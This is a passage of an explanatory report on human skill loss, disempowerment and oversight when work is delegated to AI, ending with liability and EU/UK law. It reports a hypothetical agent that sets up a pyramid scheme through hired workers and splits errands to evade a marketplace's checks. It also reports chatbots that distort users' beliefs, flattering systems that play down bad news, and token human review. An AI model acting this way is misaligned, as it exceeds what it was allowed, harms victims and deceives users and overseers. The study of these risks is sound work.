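Larger experiments found a smaller effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on fractions and reading with 1,222 people. In the first, some people had GPT-5 for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%. People who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

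Part of that gap arose because the team excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the other group, where weak participants could copy the AI's answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, the team tested people's ability beforehand instead. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

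In the second experiment, the 61% who had used the AI mainly to get answers did worst. Those who had asked it for hints solved 76% of the problems, about the same as people without AI. Again, participants had chosen how to use it. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for a correct answer, so the results can't show what happens to people who use AI at work for years.

The best evidence that using AI can instead improve learning comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The difference after a week is 0.21 standard deviations,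 about as large as the harm in the second fractions experiment.

The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Shen and Tamkin told people to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes told students to learn and paid them for doing well. With AI, the students spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. People learn more with AI only if they spend the time it saves on learning. The 9% of AI users who mostly had it do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but this advantage had disappeared when they wrote unaided a week later.

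Skilled professionals may also lose abilities they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies. Afterward, the doctors found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. But the patients in the two periods differed, and two related measures of detection didn't fall significantly. Contractor and Reyes cite a contrasting result, in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, though junior ones did not.

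None of these studies tested planning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the closest one, in which people checked claims over several weeks. AI improved their accuracy while they used it, but their accuracy on new claims immediately afterwards declined as the weeks went on.

### Why heavy delegators feel their skills are worth more

People who delegate a lot don't report losing skills. For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to samples of their sessions. Overall, 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and the share was higher among people who more often handed over whole tasks. The heaviest delegators were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Overall, 68% said they learned more with AI, with little difference between heavy and light delegators.

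A skill can become more valuable while the person gets worse at it. An organiser who runs ten events a year with agents may earn more than one who runs two without them, yet be less able to draw up a budget when the agents are down. Enthusiasm for AI may also lead people both to delegate more and to feel better about their prospects. Anthropic tried to adjust for this using how long people had used Claude, which is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

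Self-reports have some value. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people without the assistant said they had learned more, and they had. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who hadn't used it overestimated how much it would have helped. But both trials included an unaided test against which these beliefs could be checked, and the survey did not. Anthropic accepts that its data don't rule out a loss of skill.

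Records of how people use AI have the same gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show people using skills they already have, but not whether anyone is learning new ones. A company could therefore see its output rise for years before noticing that its junior staff had never learned to check the work.

Some lost skills don't matter, though. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill takes power away from people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. For an organiser, forgetting how to tell whether a plan suits the guests is much more serious than forgetting how to format a name badge.

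### How a planner can change what people want

In the weekly plan from earlier, the model dropped the visit to the organiser's mother because it looked easy to postpone. The organiser put it back. Someone who accepts such plans every week may start to think of family visits as something for quiet weeks, even though no one argued for that or decided it.

Sharma and colleagues looked for stronger forms of this influence in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude rated each conversation on three measures, each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

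| Type of potential | What could go wrong | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI distorts what the user believes | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

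Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software.

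The researchers also found signs of actual harm. The user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and to have acted against their own values in about one in 5,600. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, regretted it at once, and said things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

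Action distortion is the type closest to planning. Its most common form was a complete script, such as exactly what to write to a romantic interest and when to send it. A few people who depended heavily on Claude asked it whether to shower or eat first.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three types. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on the advice in a way that didn't fit their values, but stayed above average when users had adopted a distorted belief, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. So a company that judges its planner by user satisfaction could miss the problem or make it worse.

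The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study has other weaknesses. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but this counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, which is generous on a four-level scale. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person for a year. They would probably have counted a Sunday plan without a hospital visit as harmless.

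The most persuasive reply is that people have always taken advice, and often want to. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, and that the high ratings could reflect people really wanting someone else to decide. A model can also help people work out what they want, for example by asking what they would regret leaving undone. The study found some serious problems, though they were uncommon, but it can't show whether years of slightly skewed plans change what people care about.

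### From competition to institutions that don't need people

A company that waits for people to make decisions may have to stop doing so to keep up with rivals that let agents decide, even if none of the companies wants people to lose control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from this kind of pressure in *Gradual Disempowerment* and expect it to affect investment, government and culture as well as ordinary work. As companies and workers come to expect automation, they have less reason to pay for training, which leaves fewer people able to do the work or check it.

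People influence institutions openly by voting and by choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they need people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than most people realise. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has barely changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, people would have less money to spend, and strikes would no longer stop that work.

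A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and people who obey the law willingly, which has given even some authoritarian governments a reason to provide schools. Culture has also depended on people, so ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with those people. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

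Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, so people couldn't count on governments to protect their place in the economy. Eventually, even if no AI seized power, people would be unable to command resources or influence what happens. They might live comfortably or struggle to afford food.

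### The weakest step in the argument

People face pressure to delegate, but it has an effect only where agents do the job well enough. Many users of coding agents had stopped approving actions even before the makers made automatic approval the default. Luna's shop, by contrast, lost money, so for now its competitors have no reason to copy it.

The claim about income is weaker. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that people would still own the companies and machines. Suppose workers receive €60 of every €100 an economy produces and owners receive €40. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, owners receive the full €100. People as a group have lost nothing, but someone who lived on wages now has no income unless the government taxes the owners. The post concludes that power would concentrate in a few hands, and that Kulveit and colleagues don't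 explain how those few people would lose power too.

The claim about governments has some historical support. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares the future with oil states that depend little on their citizens' work. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia. But Saudi Arabia is arguably the better example, because its citizens are fairly prosperous and still have little say in how they are governed.

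People might also resist losing control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing forces that speed up the loss of control but omitting those that slow it down, such as protest and political conflict. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. These are good reasons to doubt that human control would decline smoothly, but they don't show that resistance would succeed, and resisting would be harder once people could no longer strike.

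Replying to a forum post of Kulveit (2025), Matthew Barnett made a different objection, that a peaceful loss of power could even be good. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and argued that few people regret it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aristocracy lost power to other people.

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from most people losing influence to everyone losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions but keep the power to change the rules later. The loss would be permanent only if they lost that power too, and the few people who controlled the leading AI companies and governments would have strong reasons to keep it.

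The Alignment Forum post does describe one way even they might fail. In this scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down bad news, and people who insist on truthful systems gradually lose ground. The finding that users rate distorting conversations highly makes this a little more plausible, though the post still describes it as much less likely than an extreme concentration of power. But an organiser who lives on a salary would gain little from a few hundred other people still being in charge.

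### Attempts to keep people practised and in charge

One way to keep people practised is to make them give something up for AI help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people had to put six objects in order using five clues. They earned one point for each puzzle they solved. In the middle part of the experiment, some people could give up 0.1 or 0.18 points to learn where one object went.

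People facing the high price asked for help about half as often as those facing the low one (3.3 times on average, compared with 6.7). Nobody had help in the first and last parts. Between those parts, people who were never offered AI improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those who had faced the high price and 1.32 for those who had faced the low one. These differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. People who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests had no clear relation to improvement. This suggests that people should try a problem before asking for help, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to do so.

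There is better evidence for giving hints instead of answers. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools, students who practised maths with unrestricted GPT-4 later did worse without it. Another group used a version that gave hints written by teachers. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that this version largely prevented the harm, while Liu and colleagues say it only partly did. Before suggesting a schedule, a planning assistant could similarly ask the user which task would cause the most trouble if it were late.

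Measures to keep people in charge have a poorer record. Editing plans didn't make people better at judging them, and people who have to approve every action soon stop paying attention. Ordinary training doesn't seem to help either. Developers often train a chatbot with a second model that scores its answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 made-up conversations that gave Claude an opening to take over a decision. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how likely Claude was to do so. The researchers suggest rewarding answers that leave people in charge, but haven't shown that this works.

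There are proposals for society as a whole, such as the tax on AI, but no results. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

An organiser can find out whether they still understand their own plans by explaining them without AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote an email about a problem at work, some of them with AI, and then had to explain the cause, without AI, to an imaginary boss who hadn't read the email. Before approving the workshop plan, the organiser could close the laptop and explain to a colleague why the hall needs 45 seats. If they can only say that the agent chose that number, they should check it by counting the names on the registration form.

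## Who is responsible when a model gives the instructions

A court can try a manager who tells an employee to do something illegal, but it can't try or fine a language model. So when a model gives the instructions, either the people and companies around it are responsible or nobody is.

### A fraud split into four errands

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an owner who tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up a pyramid scheme, a fraud in which members pay to join and earn money by recruiting others. It hires people online to do the physical work. The owner is shocked to find out what the agent has done.

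Suppose the agent posts four errands on one marketplace. One person registers a company, another books a hall for 60 people, and a third welcomes the guests and hands out forms. A fourth collects a €500 membership fee from each guest and deposits it in an account. The guests lose €30,000 in total, but each errand could be part of an honest event.

| Party | What they probably knew | What they could have done |
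|---|---|---|
| Owner | The goal, but not the method unless they read the agent's plan | Set limits, approved the plan, asked where the money came from |
| Developer | That agents sometimes break rules to reach a goal, but nothing about this scheme | Trained and tested the model to refuse fraud, watched for misuse |
| Marketplace | All four listings and the customer's account | Checked who the customer was, compared the listings, asked what they were for |
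| Workers | One errand each | Asked questions, refused to handle the cash |

Krook assesses the owner, the agent, the developer and the workers, but not the marketplace. That is a serious omission, because the marketplace had all four listings. Simple text rules would have caught many of the abusive listings on RentAHuman, but not "book a hall for 60". To catch that, the marketplace would have to compare errands from the same customer, and the agent could avoid this check by using four different sites.

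### Why there may be nobody to convict

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. Krook applies an English rule about "innocent agents", people who carry out someone else's crime without knowing it. In an old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder.

If the owner had planned the fraud, they would be in the husband's position, and the software in between wouldn't protect them. But this owner only asked for money and didn't intend a fraud, the developer didn't foresee this one, and the model isn't a legal person. If the workers knew nothing either, no one is guilty of the crime that took place. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

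Responsibility is somewhat easier to assign if someone suspected the fraud or found out about it. A worker who suspected fraud while collecting €30,000 and decided not to ask could be liable for wilful ignorance. An owner who discovers the scheme and lets it continue can no longer say they didn't intend it.

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. If an estate agent acts within the authority a landlord has given them, the landlord is normally bound by the result. A language model can't be an agent in this sense because it has no legal capacity. Some scholars would give it that capacity or make it liable itself. Krook objects that punishing a model would achieve little, since its owner could open a new chat and start again.

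The guests have a better chance of compensation through negligence law, where they have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable, but not that anyone intended the fraud. An owner could argue that nobody could have predicted a pyramid scheme. That argument will weaken as more agents misbehave in public, and it is already weak for someone who gave an agent a bank card, an open-ended goal and no supervision.

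Krook counts 20 outcomes, one for each of four parties in five scenarios. The party is clearly liable in one outcome, liable depending on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and not liable in nine. The count makes the gap in liability look wider than it is, because five of those nine outcomes are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario. A victim needs only one liable party, and in four of the five scenarios, whether there is one depends on what people knew.

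In one respect, though, the gap is wider than Krook suggests. Krook says that an owner who plans one crime can be liable for a bigger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent.

### Who should bear the risk

Krook proposes making owners and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness, where a risk is common knowledge. Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. Knowingly bypassing a model's safety measures would become an offence. The pyramid scheme is a useful test because nobody involved meant any harm.

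The new offence wouldn't apply, since the owner didn't bypass anything. Strict liability for developers probably wouldn't either. Krook compares it with the rules for chemical companies that poison a river, and 60 people losing €500 each is not a disaster on that scale.

Krook also suggests judging a developer's state of mind by its policies and practices, an idea from Australian company law. That would help the guests if the developer had skipped its safety tests. A careful developer might still release an agent that does this, because current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to the UK's AI Security Institute (quoted in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

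For owners, Krook borrows from the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keepers of some animals liable for the damage they do. Under it, a tiger's keeper is liable regardless of what they knew, but a dog's keeper is generally liable only if they knew about the trait that made it dangerous. Krook's version for agents is closer to the dog rule, so an owner whose agent had never misbehaved before would not be liable. A tiger rule would make the owner liable for the pyramid scheme, but it would be harsh on someone whose agent had only ever booked halls.

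The proposal for strict liability is weakest when applied to workers. Strict liability encourages people to take precautions, but the person handing out forms had none to take. Workers could also become convenient targets because, as Krook points out, they may be the only people the police can find if the owner is anonymous. Krook's other suggestion, a duty to take reasonable care, is fairer. It would require the worker collecting the cash to ask questions, but would not require the person who booked the hall to uncover a fraud.

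The best rule for this case would probably require the owner to compensate the guests regardless of intent, and reserve criminal punishment for people who knew or chose not to know. The owner set the goal, supplied the card, could read the agent's records and stood to gain. The rule would work only if victims could find the owner, so marketplaces would have to check who their customers are.

### EU rules on software that manages people

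Workers can also be harmed, for example when software cuts off their income by mistake. Three EU laws require some human involvement in such decisions.

| Law | Whom it protects | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Anyone facing a decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Software may not make the decision alone, with some exceptions | May 2018 |
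| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital labour platforms | A human must decide on suspensions and dismissals | 2 December 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People affected by high-risk AI, including AI used to hire and manage staff | Developers must build systems that people can oversee and override | 2 December 2027 |

Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person normally has the right to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

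In August, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking these rules. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered the years 2018 to 2022. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

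The European Union's Platform Work Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), presumes that a person is an employee if a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell people which automated systems they use and what those systems take into account. They may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. They must also give written reasons for suspending or removing someone or refusing to pay them.

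These duties apply to companies that organise paid work as an essential part of an online service and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. They could apply to RentAHuman for errands done in the EU, wherever the company is based. The directive would be harder to apply to a customer's own agent that wrongly rejects a worker's photos, because the customer isn't the platform. It probably doesn't cover Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, because the café sells coffee, not an online service that organises people's work. A model manages the baristas there, and the GDPR still protects them.

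Member states had until 2 December to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

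Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by 1 December. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and last year it fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late. But until a country adopts the gig work directive, a worker there generally can't use it against a private company.

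Subcontracting in Germany can also leave delivery riders unsure who employs them. Germany's upper house has suggested making platforms employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support the idea in *Employees without Employers*. The directive doesn't require direct employment, but it entitles people hired through an intermediary to the same protection as people hired by the platform. Without a rule like this, a company could avoid its duties by adding another company to the chain, much as the agent hid its fraud by adding workers.

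The AI Act's rules on human oversight are further from taking effect. Article 14 would require, for example, that a person overseeing a system that recommends dismissals be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a regulation adopted this year delayed the rules for such systems by 16 months but left the duty of human oversight unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and says the delay only gives the EU more time. Since August, the Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, so a worker would learn that an agent had hired them but not what the errand was for.

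California's legislature passed a similar rule, the No Robo Bosses Act, in September 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, objecting that its notice requirements covered even harmless tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has banned uses that discriminate, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision.

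### When a human signature is a real review

Because Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that software makes alone, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". European regulators have said in guidance that a token gesture isn't enough to avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply when a manager always follows a model's recommendations to dismiss employees.

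Suppose a ride-hailing platform's software recommends suspending a driver for fraud after ten cancelled trips. A reviewer who has only a fraud score can do little except agree with it. To judge the case, the reviewer needs the trip records and the driver's explanation, such as a street closed by roadworks. The reviewer also needs to know what the score measures and how often it is wrong.

Reviewers also need enough time. If the software makes 200 recommendations a day and one person reviews them all in eight hours, each driver's case gets 2 minutes and 24 seconds. At 20 minutes per case, one person can review 24 a day, so the platform needs nine reviewers. Paying them would remove some of the savings that made automation attractive, so companies are tempted to hire too few.

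Finally, reviewers must be able to refuse without damaging their own careers. The directive covers much of this. The people who oversee automated decisions must have the training, competence and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The directive also requires "sufficient human resources", but sets no minimum time per case. The separate rule on suspensions and dismissals requires only that "a human being" decide, so a platform could argue that any person qualifies.

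Appeal outcomes are a better test of reviewers than approval rates. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, described by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. If a platform's reviewers approved 98% of suspensions and nearly half were then overturned on appeal, the reviewers would be adding little. A platform could also include some cases it knows to be wrong, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and count how many the reviewers catch.

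The company that reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss at Andon Market had also prompted it, so the review wasn't independent. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that people affected by an agent need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and get a remedy. They also warn that a takeover button doesn't prove that anyone has effective control.

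Krook doubts that human review can close the responsibility gap, because agents make too many decisions and it is hard to tell in advance which ones matter. The pyramid scheme partly supports this doubt. If the owner had approved the four errands one at a time, they would have seen a company registration, a hall, some forms and a fee. Having to approve one page explaining how the scheme would make money would have given them a much better chance of spotting the fraud.

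### What the British proposal would cover

On 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this during its G20 presidency next year.

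The proposal is mainly about the most advanced models, especially AI that could improve itself without human direction. It could still help in cases like the pyramid scheme. Developers might have to report such cases and show outside experts how often their agents turn to fraud when told to make money. That would make such frauds easier to foresee, which would help victims sue.

But the proposal doesn't cover who compensates the guests, what a marketplace must check or whether a worker is an employee. It also doesn't give anyone a right to reasons or an appeal. A platform could have complete control of its software and still use it to suspend drivers without hearing their side.

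The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. Companies there may now let software make most significant decisions about people, as long as those people can ask for human intervention and contest the result.
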